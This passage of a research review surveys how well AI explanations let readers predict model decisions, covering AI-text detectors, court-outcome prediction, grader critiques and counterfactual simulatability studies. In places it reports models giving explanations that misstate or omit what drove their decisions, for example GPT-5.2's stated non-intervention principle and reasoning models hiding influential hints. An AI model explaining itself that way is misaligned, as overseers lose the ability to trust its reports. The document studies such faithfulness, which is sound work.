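Some of READER's reasons do not match the passage. It correctly attributed a cat food review to an AI, partly because the review was "praising taste while emphasizing convenience", but the review mentions neither. In another correct verdict, READER cited the repetition of "even known me", a phrase that occurs only once. Someone who sees only the explanation can't notice either mistake. Su and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate READER's successes, so the examples don't show how common such mistakes are.

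READER's training may explain why its explanations and verdicts agree so closely. GPT-5 wrote the example explanations, and Su and colleagues kept only those with the right format and a correct label. READER learned from 19,684 such examples, then continued with reinforcement learning on 77,103 passages that had a correct label but no explanation. After this training, it was right 94.3 percent of the time when told to give only a verdict, one percentage point less than when it also gave reasons. The near-perfect recovery shows that READER seldom argues for one verdict and gives the other, but not that the features it names led to the verdict or that a person could use them to predict one.

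### Passages from human rights cases

READER writes its own reasons and can word them to fit the verdict, whereas some other methods explain a decision by copying passages from the case. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) tests two of these methods on a classifier that reads the facts of a case and predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. MaRC looks for a small set of passages that is enough to preserve the classifier's prediction and whose removal weakens it. ISR scores the words in several ways and picks, for each case, the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

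In a pilot, legal experts judged the passages from five cases one at a time and found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 gave any support to a finding of violation. Namazov and colleagues concluded that a single passage conveys very little but the whole set can still be informative, and they dropped the passage-by-passage ratings from the main study.

For the main study, one expert read all the passages from each of ten cases together, without the surrounding text, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to infer one. The expert answered no to both questions in nine cases for ISR's passages and in seven for MaRC's, so even whole sets were seldom informative.

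Many of the passages were fragments such as "stated that, based" or parts of dates. The expert described the set from one property case, *Malayevy v. Russia*, as random words. A second expert, who knew that the Court had found a violation, had chosen passages from the same ten cases by hand. These were mostly whole paragraphs that kept the events in order, and Namazov and colleagues report that they were far more sufficient than the models' passages. They totaled 3,959 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 5,183 for MaRC's, so a lack of length does not explain why the models' passages were less sufficient.

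The expert judged whether the passages supported a violation rather than predicting the outcome blind, and the Court had found a violation in all ten cases. The results therefore can't show whether passages from these cases differ from passages from cases without a violation. An expert with very high standards would have rejected the passages from both kinds of case.

Namazov and colleagues also gave the passages to the classifier itself and measured how well it predicted the Court's outcome, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two outcomes. They then measured how much of the classifier's confidence in its original prediction the passages preserved, where 0 is no better than a blank text and 1 means no loss.

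| Text given to the classifier | Macro-F1 for the Court's outcome | Confidence preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| MaRC's passages | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| ISR's passages | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Passages with the highest attention weights | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| All the facts | 0.77 | 1 |

Attention weights are the weights the classifier itself gives to words. The passages they picked out predicted the outcome nearly as well as the full facts, but preserved hardly more of the classifier's confidence than random passages did. MaRC's passages preserved more confidence but predicted the outcome less well. The first measure, F1, is based on what the Court decided, and Namazov and colleagues note that it counts only labels and so misses changes in confidence. The second is based on what the classifier had predicted, so only it tests whether the passages explain the classifier's decision.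 By that measure, ISR's passages were barely better than chance.

Three language models were also tested as substitutes for the expert. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters agreed most closely with the expert, with a kappa of 0.40 on whether the passages were sufficient. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With only 30 sets of passages, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71, so this is weak support for replacing a legal expert with a model.

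### Judgments written after the outcome

The classifier in this study read only the facts of each case. Predicting the outcome from the full judgment would be easier but less meaningful, because judges write judgments to justify an outcome they have already reached. Soh (2024), in *Discovering Significant Topics from Legal Decisions with Selective Inference*, expresses the problem as a formula for how the text *D* comes about:

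*D* = *t*(*Y*, *X*, *W*, *J*)

Here *Y* is the outcome, *X* the legal factors, *W* other influences such as political ideology, *J* the judge's writing style, and *t* the process of writing. Predicting *Y* from *D* partly means predicting the outcome from itself. The same problem arises when predicting a model's decision from an explanation that rationalizes it.

Soh studied 22,653 disputes in which trademark holders claimed internet domain names. To hide the outcome, he deleted the sections containing the decision and the panel's reasoning, along with words such as "transfer" and "deny". He warns that this may not be enough, because a judge can arrange even the facts section to favor the result.

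Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer (2021) make the same point in *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* about Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, where judges and clerks draft the facts together with the legal reasoning and often word them to support it. Niklaus and colleagues still gave their models only the facts, because they are the part of a judgment closest to a neutral description of the case. Waiting for the legal reasoning would also leave a prediction of little use, since court clerks estimated that the reasoning takes about 85 percent of the drafting time, or half in criminal cases.

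The best models reached a macro-F1 of about 0.68 to 0.70 in German and French using only the facts. The court dismissed about four in five of the test cases, so always predicting dismissal would have scored roughly 0.45. Some of the gain over that baseline may come from how the court worded the facts, but it's impossible to tell how much from this study. Niklaus and colleagues suspect outright leakage in a 2017 study by Şulea and colleagues, which used the entire case description and reported very high scores on French Supreme Court cases.

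Using documents written before the decision instead would remove the judge's influence, but lawyers write many of these and learn to present facts persuasively.

The recorded outcomes can be wrong too. Namazov and colleagues checked a widely used 2019 dataset of European Court of Human Rights cases and found that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labeled "no violation" were real findings of no violation. Most of the others were inadmissible, so the Court had never ruled on whether a violation occurred. A model could score well on this dataset by recognizing inadmissible applications, without learning anything about why the Court finds violations.

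### Whether a grader's critique supports its score

Automated graders write critiques in large numbers, and developers often use their scores to train other models. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether the critiques support the scores. They used judge models to assess answers to medical and scientific questions against written criteria. They then gave a separate auditor model each answer, criterion, critique and verdict to check whether the critique logically supported the verdict.

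The auditor was told to accept a critique as support for a verdict of "met" only if it covered every part of the criterion. One missing part was enough to support "not met". The auditor had to count a critique as inconsistent if it was too vague to justify its verdict, and to ignore whether it would have graded the answer differently itself.

Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of running the judge in eight combinations of judge, answering model and subject. In seven of the eight, critiques were more consistent with the verdict when the judge gave the verdict before the critique. This is to be expected, because a judge that has already given a verdict can fit the critique to it, whereas a critique written first may support a different verdict from the one the judge then gives.

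Verdicts of "met" or "not met" were also more consistent with their critiques than scores from 0 to 10 were, again in seven of the eight combinations, even though the auditor allowed for small differences in the scores. A critique that lists two omissions clearly supports "not met", but it's harder to say whether it supports a 4 or a 6.

Assessing all criteria at once made the critiques of the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, substantially less consistent, and had a mixed effect on GPT-OSS-20B. Part of the decline may come from the auditor's rules, which require a more complete critique for a verdict of "met". The smaller judge gave that verdict more often when it assessed all criteria together. The rules can't explain why giving the verdict first improved consistency, because that also made "met" more common.

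Consistency is a weaker requirement than passing an explanation-only test. The auditor already knows the verdict and only has to judge whether the critique adequately supports it, while a reader in an explanation-only test has to predict the verdict. For example, the critique "The response discusses treatment but could be more specific" might seem to support either verdict. An experimenter could hide the verdict from the auditor, ask for a prediction, and compare the results with predictions made from the criterion alone.

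### Explanations of wrong decisions

If a good model's explanations are less clear when it is wrong, an average over all cases will hide this, because the model is usually right. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared the explanations that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gave for its right and wrong decisions. The model labeled 25,000 film reviews (96.5 percent correctly), 7,458 news articles (84.7 percent) and 70,000 short descriptions of things such as albums and companies (96.9 percent), and explained each label.

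Patil then trained simple linear classifiers on the same tasks. A linear classifier gives every word a weight for each label, so Patil could list the words in a text that counted most strongly for or against a label. In a film review, "excellent" might support the label "positive" and "boring" might count against it. Patil measured what share of each list also appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation.

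On all three datasets, explanations of correct decisions mentioned more of the supporting words and substantially fewer of the contradicting ones than explanations of wrong decisions did. This held for two types of linear classifier and for lists of three, five or seven words.

Whether explanations of wrong decisions undermine themselves depends on which label the cited words contradict. Patil refers to the predicted label in the general account, but uses the label predicted by the linear classifier in the detailed procedure. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 wrongly calls a favorable review negative and cites the word "boring", while the linear classifier correctly calls it positive. "Boring" contradicts the classifier's label but supports DeepSeek-R1's, so a reader of the explanation would easily predict DeepSeek-R1's label. If Patil measured against DeepSeek-R1's own label instead, the contradicting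 word would be something like "excellent", which might well mislead the reader.

The method also checks only whether a word appears. It counts "The acting is excellent, but the plot ruins the film" as mentioning "excellent", although the sentence supports a negative label. Patil's results therefore show that explanations of right and wrong decisions differ in which words they mention, but do not show whether wrong decisions are harder to predict from their explanations.

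When label words were masked in READER's results, the classifier failed to recover 2.2 percent of the wrong verdicts and 0.13 percent of the correct ones. The error rate was about 17 times higher for wrong verdicts, but the classifier still recovered about 98 percent of them. The reservations about how Su and colleagues scored the results apply to these figures.

### When recovery was high and when it was low

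The detector and court results differ partly because the studies predicted different things. Su and colleagues' classifier had to predict READER's own verdict, which READER's explanations can in principle reveal every time. In the court studies, the target was a court's decision. Namazov and colleagues' classifier reached only 0.77 even with all the facts, so passages chosen to explain its predictions could hardly have revealed the Court's decision much better.

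Experience with similar explanations also helps a reader predict decisions. A classifier trained on thousands of READER's explanations can learn READER's vocabulary, whereas the legal expert read each set of passages without such training. Unlike lawyers, the court-case classifier doesn't need passages to make sense, and it could predict decisions almost as well from fragments chosen by attention weights as from the full facts.

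A verdict can still be easy to recover from its explanation when the explanation is written first. READER always works in this order and almost never contradicts itself, while the judges tested by Zhang and colleagues were less consistent when they wrote the critique first. This is probably because READER was trained on explanations that always ended in the matching label, while the judges were only prompted.

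None of this separates the evidence in READER's explanations from their wording. A facts-only control could do so by replacing each explanation with a list such as "conversational tone, colloquialisms, no anecdotes". If a person or a prompted model identified the verdict from these lists little more than 50 percent of the time, that would suggest the wording was mainly what gave the verdict away. Users would then learn little from the explanations about which features point to AI writing.

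## Predicting decisions on altered cases

Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation of one case lets a reader predict the model's decision on an altered one. An explanation that only restates the original verdict doesn't help, because the reader needs a rule to apply to the altered case, such as which facts count and in which direction.

### One patient at two ages

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, illustrate the test with two patients whose records differ only in age. With some invented details, it runs like this:

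1. The deciding model reads the record of a man in his forties who has chest pain but normal test results. It decides that he doesn't have heart disease and explains why.
2. The experimenter changes his age to 65 and leaves everything else alone.
3. The reader sees the original record, the decision and the altered record, and predicts what the model will decide about the older man.
4. The reader then sees the explanation too and predicts again.
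5. The deciding model reads the altered record without seeing its earlier answer and makes a new decision, which the experimenter compares with both predictions.

Suppose the model now diagnoses heart disease. If it had explained the first decision with "His tests are normal and he is still young for heart disease", the reader would have had good reason to expect the change. If it had written only "His tests are normal", the reader would probably have predicted the same decision and been wrong, because the explanation left out his age, which affected the decision.

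Even the better explanation doesn't give the age at which the model's decision would change. A reader might use it to predict the outcome correctly for a man of 65 but wrongly for a man of 52. A single pair is also weak evidence, so experimenters average over many pairs.

### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* applied this test to free-text explanations by language models in 2023. In its opening example, GPT-4 answers that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explains that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork for religious reasons. The explanation is sensible and factually correct, but it would lead a reader to expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, and GPT-4 says the opposite.

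The paper tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on answering yes-no questions from StrategyQA and on picking the more helpful of two replies to an online post. Language models wrote up to ten altered cases for each explanation. People (for StrategyQA) or GPT-4 (for the online posts) then used the explanation to infer the tested model's answer to each altered case, or marked the case as unpredictable.

Let *C* be the set of altered cases that the reader considered predictable, *h*(*x*′) the answer the reader inferred for case *x*′, and *d*(*x*′) the model's real answer. The paper defines two measures:

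precision = (1/|*C*|) Σ **1**[*h*(*x*′) = *d*(*x*′)], summed over the cases in *C*

generality = 1 − the average similarity between two different cases in *C*

Precision is the share of inferences that are correct. Generality is higher when an explanation applies to more varied cases. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it supports predictions about more kinds of people and food, even if those predictions are wrong.

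| Precision, percent | GPT-3.5, reasons first | GPT-3.5, answer first | GPT-4, reasons first | GPT-4, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Choosing the better reply | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

GPT-4's explanations were more precise, but whether a model explained itself before or after answering made no clear difference. Precision was also almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation, with a correlation of about 0.02. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38, so noise in the ratings can't explain why the link is so weak. To check the method, the researchers made the model argue for the answer it had rejected, and precision on StrategyQA dropped from 83.4 to 38.2 percent.

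The study measured no baseline, so these figures don't show how many answers a reader could have guessed from the first question and answer alone. It also left out the cases that readers found unpredictable, about four in ten for StrategyQA, so an explanation that supports few predictions can still have perfect precision.

Some altered cases also tested something other than the explanation. The researchers prompted a model to write new questions, and one sample case starts with whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a pea on it. The explanation gives the bird's weight as 2 grams and the pea's as 1 gram, so the answer is no. The altered question asks whether a pea could balance a dollar bill, and the expected answer is yes, because a bill also weighs about a gram.

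Mayne and colleagues object that the reader has to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs, which the explanation doesn't mention. If the model thinks a bill weighs 2 grams, it will answer no, and the explanation will count as imprecise even though the model compared the weights just as it had before. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* discusses this kind of mismatch. Its annotators were told to fill gaps in an explanation with their own knowledge, because finding out what the model believes in every case would take too long.

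### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues add the missing baseline by measuring the simulatability gain, and they rescale it because a reader who is already right most of the time has little room to improve. With *x* for the original case, *d* for the decision on it, *e* for the explanation and *x*′ for the altered case, the normalized simulatability gain is

NSG = [Acc(*x*, *d*, *x*′, *e*) − Acc(*x*, *d*, *x*′)] / [1 − Acc(*x*, *d*, *x*′)]

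where Acc is the reader's accuracy when it sees the material in brackets. If explanations raise accuracy from 0.80 to 0.87, the gain is 0.07 and the largest possible gain was 0.20, so NSG is 0.07 / 0.20 = 0.35. The explanations corrected the equivalent of 35 percent of the reader's errors. The same 0.07 on top of a baseline of 0.60 would give only 0.175.

NSG is 1 when prediction is perfect and 0 when explanations make no difference. It has no lower limit. If explanations reduced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.60, NSG would be −1, and it could fall further from a higher baseline. NSG is also unstable when the baseline is high. Improving from 96 to 98 correct predictions out of 100 gives an NSG of 0.5, although only two more predictions are correct.

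Mayne and colleagues used seven datasets. In six, the model made a yes-no prediction from a person's record about heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, a bank's marketing offer, or whether an employee would soon leave. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups.

They paired similar existing records rather than inventing changes. They sorted numbers such as age into ranges, then matched each record with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. For Moral Machines, they generated scenarios with the same kinds of characters in different numbers. The employee records are also synthetic, so only five of the seven datasets describe real people. They drew 1,000 pairs from each dataset, or 7,000 in all.

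The study tested 18 deciding models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and averaged the results over five model readers. Where a correct answer existed, the deciding models gave it only about 58 percent of the time, so a reader could not score well just by solving the task.

### How much the explanations helped

Explanations improved prediction for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0 to 36.5 percent in normalized terms. The table shows six of the models.

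| Deciding model | Reader's accuracy without explanation | With explanation | Gain in points | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

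The smallest models had the least helpful explanations, but above a fairly small size, larger models' explanations were no more helpful. Gemma 3 4B, which can run on a laptop, had the highest NSG. Longer reasoning made no difference for GPT-5.2 and helped only slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

NSG varied more between datasets than between models, averaging 42.8 percent for diabetes and 6.0 percent for Moral Machines. On Moral Machines, the explanations of all the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made readers worse at predicting decisions. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −44.9 to −17.4. Mayne and colleagues also tried the method on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, using altered cases written by a model. Qwen 3 32B scored 9.4 percent and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9 percent. Explanations of moral and social judgments may be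 less informative in general, but two datasets aren't enough to establish this.

The gain also depended on the reader. The two strongest readers, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, started at about 78 and 79 percent and improved by about 5 points. The other three started between 65 and 68 percent and improved by 11 or 12 points. The readers ranked the deciding models fairly similarly, with a coefficient of concordance of 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings.

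Much of the improvement came from cases in which the decision stayed the same. Without explanations, the readers predicted too many changes. In these cases, Qwen 3 32B as the reader wrongly predicted a change 38.8 percent of the time without the explanation and 20.4 percent with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate fell from 17.2 to 11.8 percent. Evidently the readers tended to treat any difference between two records as important, and the explanations helped them ignore some of these differences.

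This makes it harder to tell whether the explanations also helped readers spot real changes. With Qwen 3 32B as the reader, accuracy rose by 18.4 points on unchanged decisions but by only 11.9 points overall, so it must have risen less on changed decisions. If more than about 65 percent of the decisions stayed the same, accuracy on changed decisions fell. That share is plausible when two records differ in at most two features, but it can't be calculated from the averages. Separate scores for changed and unchanged decisions would settle the question. It would also help to know the score of a reader who always repeats the first decision, since such a reader never predicts a false change.

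The ranking of models changes when readers in the baseline condition see only the altered case, without the original decision. Compared with this baseline, seeing the original decision and its explanation together improved readers' predictions most for Qwen 3 0.6B, the model with the lowest NSG in the main test. Qwen 3 0.6B gave almost the same answer to every case in a dataset, so readers learned a lot from one decision and had little need of the explanation.

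### Misleading explanations and inconsistent decisions

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing it. Between about 5 and 15 percent of explanations met this definition, with a rate of 15.1 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B and roughly 6 to 9 percent for the larger models. Readers didn't have to be right beforehand for an explanation to count, so some of these explanations may only have failed to correct a mistake the readers would have made anyway.

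In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it followed the principle of not intervening. When the men and women traded places, it swerved. It spared the women both times, and a reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted the second decision wrongly. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same on this pair.

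Such cases could mean that models hide their use of sensitive attributes. To test this, Mayne and colleagues compared how often explanations were highly misleading when a given feature had changed and when it had not. For income predictions, changing a person's race, sex or age made no difference to the rate, while changing their education raised it by 40 or 60 percent (the paper gives both figures). For breast cancer predictions, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy raised the rate most, by 83 percent. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble putting the important considerations into words. Individual explanations still left out sensitive attributes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned neither race nor marital status when explaining one income prediction, then changed its prediction when those attributes changed.

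Some prediction errors are unavoidable because models don't always decide the same case the same way. If a model diagnoses heart disease in nine out of ten runs on the same record, even a reader who knows this can expect to be right only 90 percent of the time. To find the highest score a reader could expect, Mayne and colleagues ran two deciding models repeatedly on every altered case and calculated the score of a reader who always predicts the most common decision.

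| Deciding model | Measured NSG | Highest possible NSG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 35.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% |

The explanations therefore produced a little under half of the possible gain for Qwen and a little under two fifths for Gemma. Inconsistent decisions account for part of the shortfall, but most of it must come from the explanations or from how readers used them.

An accurate explanation of an arbitrary choice also doesn't help a reader predict the model's decisions. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that the two outcomes were equivalent and that it had picked one only because it had to. That may have been accurate, but a reader who believes it can only guess what the model would choose in an altered version of the case.

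### Swapping in another model's explanation

An explanation could help a reader without containing anything specific to the model that wrote it. For example, a sensible paragraph about heart disease may remind the reader which symptoms matter, but any competent model could write one. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models, written by a model that had made the same decision on the original case. They also excluded readers from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation.

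| Family of the deciding model | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations in every family, and none of the confidence intervals for the difference includes zero. But other models' explanations still produced 88 to 95 percent of the gain. The differences are measured in points of NSG, so the advantage in accuracy was only about half a point to just over one point.

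An example from the employee data shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited her salary, position, age and education. In the altered case, she had more education and had been at the company longer, and the two models disagreed about whether she would leave. All five readers predicted the decision correctly from the deciding model's own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

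Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning that a model has information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks. Part of the difference could come from the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which it can draw on in its explanation. The Gemma models don't write such reasoning and still had an advantage, though it was the smallest.

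The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than that outsiders can't obtain this information. The other models were explaining their own decisions, which happened to agree with the deciding model's on that case. They had not studied the deciding model and were not trying to explain it. An outside model that had seen hundreds of the deciding model's decisions might have noticed that it gives a lot of weight to length of employment and written a better explanation than the deciding model did. A model may also tend to mention the facts it gives weight to even if it can't observe how it reached a particular decision. Mayne and colleagues treat NSG as a measure of faithfulness, but that requires further argument.

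### Two studies with conflicting results

Hong and Roth ran two similar studies in 2026 and got very different results for different questions and readers. The first returned to StrategyQA and compared follow-up questions written freely by language models with four controlled kinds of edit:

| Edit | Original question | Altered question |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an assumption | Did the king of France visit Berlin? | If France had a president instead of a king, would the president visit Berlin? |
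| Replacing a term | Could a cheetah outrun a car? | Could a cheetah outrun a sports car? |
| Changing a quantity | Do all birds fly? | Do some birds fly? |
| Adding context | Is this animal a good pet? | Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet? |

Explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 30 percentage points for a weaker model reader and about 15 for a stronger one. As in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, it made little difference whether the deciding model reasoned before answering or justified its answer afterwards.

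The 28 human participants' accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. For these participants, the explanations mostly added confidence, although Hong and Roth describe them as helpful to people.

Part of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring. The model readers first decided whether they had enough information to infer an answer, while the human participants always had to guess. Without explanations, the weaker model reader scored 40.5 percent on the questions with added context, worse than random guessing between yes and no. This suggests that the score counted unanswered questions as errors. If so, explanations could raise the score just by making the reader more likely to answer.

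People's accuracy depended more on the kind of edit than on the explanations. Without explanations, they predicted 82 percent of the answers correctly when a quantity had changed and 36 percent when an assumption had changed. Explanations improved accuracy by at most six percentage points for any kind of question. The participants' comments suggest that this was because some follow-up questions changed a condition the explanation had not discussed. Participants did well when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. Explanations could also mislead people. After reading one that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a participant wrongly concluded that the model would judge police officers' work dangerous.

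In the second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, three models answered questions about short Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to a second question about each passage. The table shows how much each type of explanation increased the share of answers GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation of the first answer | Increase in percentage points, by deciding model |
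|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The same influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The word or words that most influenced the answer | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Reasoning written before the answer was now far more useful than a justification written afterwards. Mayne and colleagues found the reverse for the Qwen models, whose short explanations helped readers more than their much longer private reasoning. The difference may come from the tasks. Reasoning about a passage tends to describe its contents, which can help with other questions about it, but a patient's record is already short and complete, so describing it may add little.

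The experimenters picked each follow-up question here at random from the other questions about the passage, rather than making a small change to the original. The two could therefore be unrelated, or so close that the explanation of one answered the other. In a published example, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. In its reasoning about the first question, the deciding model had already written that the passage never mentions this office, only an Office of Western Medicine. The reader correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. This is a form of label leakage, even though the reasoning was about a different question.

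This study also swapped explanations between models. Llama 3's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama 3 by 24.0 points, and about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. The fairer comparison for the second figure is the average gain of 20.3 points from those two models' own reasoning. By this measure, about 90 percent of the benefit came from information another model could supply, close to the share in the swap by Mayne and colleagues.

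### Free text and open questions

Predicted summaries are harder to check than predicted diagnoses. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* gives the example of a model that explains a summary by saying that named people and places are important. A reader can then expect the model's next summary to include names, but many different summaries would fit that prediction. The paper suggests showing the reader the model's real summary among several false ones. If the false ones leave out the names, a reader who trusts the explanation should be able to pick out the real one.

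*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to news summaries and medical suggestions. Explanations helped users predict the summaries, but left much room for improvement on the medical suggestions. Limpijankit and colleagues think the test may suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones, which fits the hummingbird example. A model's summarizing style can carry over from one article to the next, but readers can infer little about what it knows of one illness from its advice on another.

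If a model is good at calculus, a textbook will help a reader predict its answers, although the book contains nothing about the model. To avoid this problem, *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) uses yes-no questions that have no correct answer, on matters of judgment such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. Each question comes from a template with five blanks, and some of the phrases used to fill them appear only in the test questions.

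The reader, GPT-4, had to predict the probability that the model would answer yes. It saw the ten most similar training questions with the model's answers and, in some conditions, an explanation of each. It never saw an explanation of the test question. If *y* is the model's probability of answering yes and *q* is the reader's prediction, the error on one question is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

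KL = *y* log(*y*/*q*) + (1 − *y*) log((1 − *y*)/(1 − *q*))

which is 0 for a perfect prediction. Mills and colleagues tested two small models, Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna:

| Average error | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The model's own written explanation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A similar question that got a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Two methods that highlight influential words also did no better than giving no explanation. Mills and colleagues conclude that no method beat the control on average. Vicuna's own explanations look harmful here mainly because of one topic, questions about a model's awareness of its situation, where the error was 0.27 with them and 0.12 without. On the other 11 topics, they made almost no difference.

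Several things could explain why these results differ from the gains that Mayne and colleagues found. Readers in *ALMANACS* already had ten of the model's decisions to learn from, so an explanation had to add something beyond those. The deciding models were also small and dated from 2023, and small models gave the least helpful explanations in the later study. The subject may also matter, since Moral Machines produced the lowest gains in that study.

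### Choosing the altered cases

An altered case can be too close to the original to test an explanation well. If a bank's applicant earns one euro more a month, almost any reader will predict the same decision without an explanation. In Hong and Roth's study, many participants were already right about follow-up questions that nearly paraphrased the original, because they expected the model to be consistent. A test made up of such cases would show little gain from even the best explanation.

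Explanations also become less useful as the cases differ more. NSG for Qwen 3 32B fell each time Mayne and colleagues raised the maximum number of features in which records could differ, from one to three to five. An explanation of why a man in his forties probably doesn't have heart disease may not mention the factors that matter for an older woman with abnormal test results.

Changing one feature at a time can produce descriptions of people who couldn't exist. Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method to their data and got a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later, and an executive on an entry-level salary. A model's decision about such a person is weak evidence of how it treats real people, and a reader can't be sure whether the model will detect the contradiction.

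Pairing existing records prevents most of these contradictions, but it makes some questions harder to test. If nearly all of a lender's applicants from one postcode have low incomes, the records may contain few pairs that differ only in postcode. An auditor would need such pairs to find out whether the model uses postcode. Mayne and colleagues also made sure that each group of similar records contained a mix of real outcomes, such as patients with and without heart disease, but the model may still make the same decision for every record in a group.

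Choosing follow-up questions based on the explanation can miss factors that the explanation omits. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* told the question-writing model to produce follow-ups whose answers it could confidently guess from the explanation. This avoids irrelevant questions, but it concentrates the test on what the explanation mentions. Suppose a bank's model refuses applicants who have large debts and also applicants from a certain postcode, and it explains one refusal by the debts alone. Questions about larger and smaller debts could all confirm the explanation if none of them involved that postcode. Detecting the omission requires changing facts that the explanation leaves out, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5's income prediction.

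*Do Models Explain Themselves?* recommends that users and developers decide which altered cases matter for their purpose. For a bank's own staff, these might be typical applicants with slightly different incomes and debts. An auditor looking for discrimination would need pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode or sex, even if such pairs are rare in practice. The same explanations could score well on the first set and badly on the second.

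## Whether a predictive explanation is a faithful one

Mayne and colleagues measure an explanation's faithfulness by how well it helps a reader predict the model's decisions on altered cases. This assumes that an explanation that helps with prediction also reflects how the model makes its decisions. The two properties often occur together, but an explanation can have either one without the other.

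Faithfulness can mean two things. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) calls an explanation faithful in the "explanatory" sense if it reflects how the model reached its decision. "Causal" faithfulness also requires the decision to depend on the text of the explanation. A letter that the bank's model writes after refusing a loan can be faithful only in the explanatory sense, because the refusal can't have depended on it. Reasoning that the model writes before deciding can be faithful in both senses.

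### Correct predictions from the wrong reasons

Suppose a branch manager has added a note to a loan file saying "I would turn this one down." The bank's model refuses the loan because of the note and would otherwise have approved it, but its letter cites only the applicant's debts. Like the earlier letter that cited debts when the real cause was a postcode, this one passes the explanation-only test. To find the problem, an experimenter would have to delete the note and run the model again. The model would then approve the loan, although the debts had not changed.

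Researchers have run experiments like this on chains of thought. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, in which models relied on hidden cues but left them out of their reasoning. It also cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that newer reasoning models seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

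*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) changed the model's internal state instead of its prompt. The experimenters recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, before it began to reason. They averaged the activations for each final answer, and the difference between the averages gave them a direction that predicted the answer before the model reasoned. When they pushed the activations along this direction, the model changed its answer.

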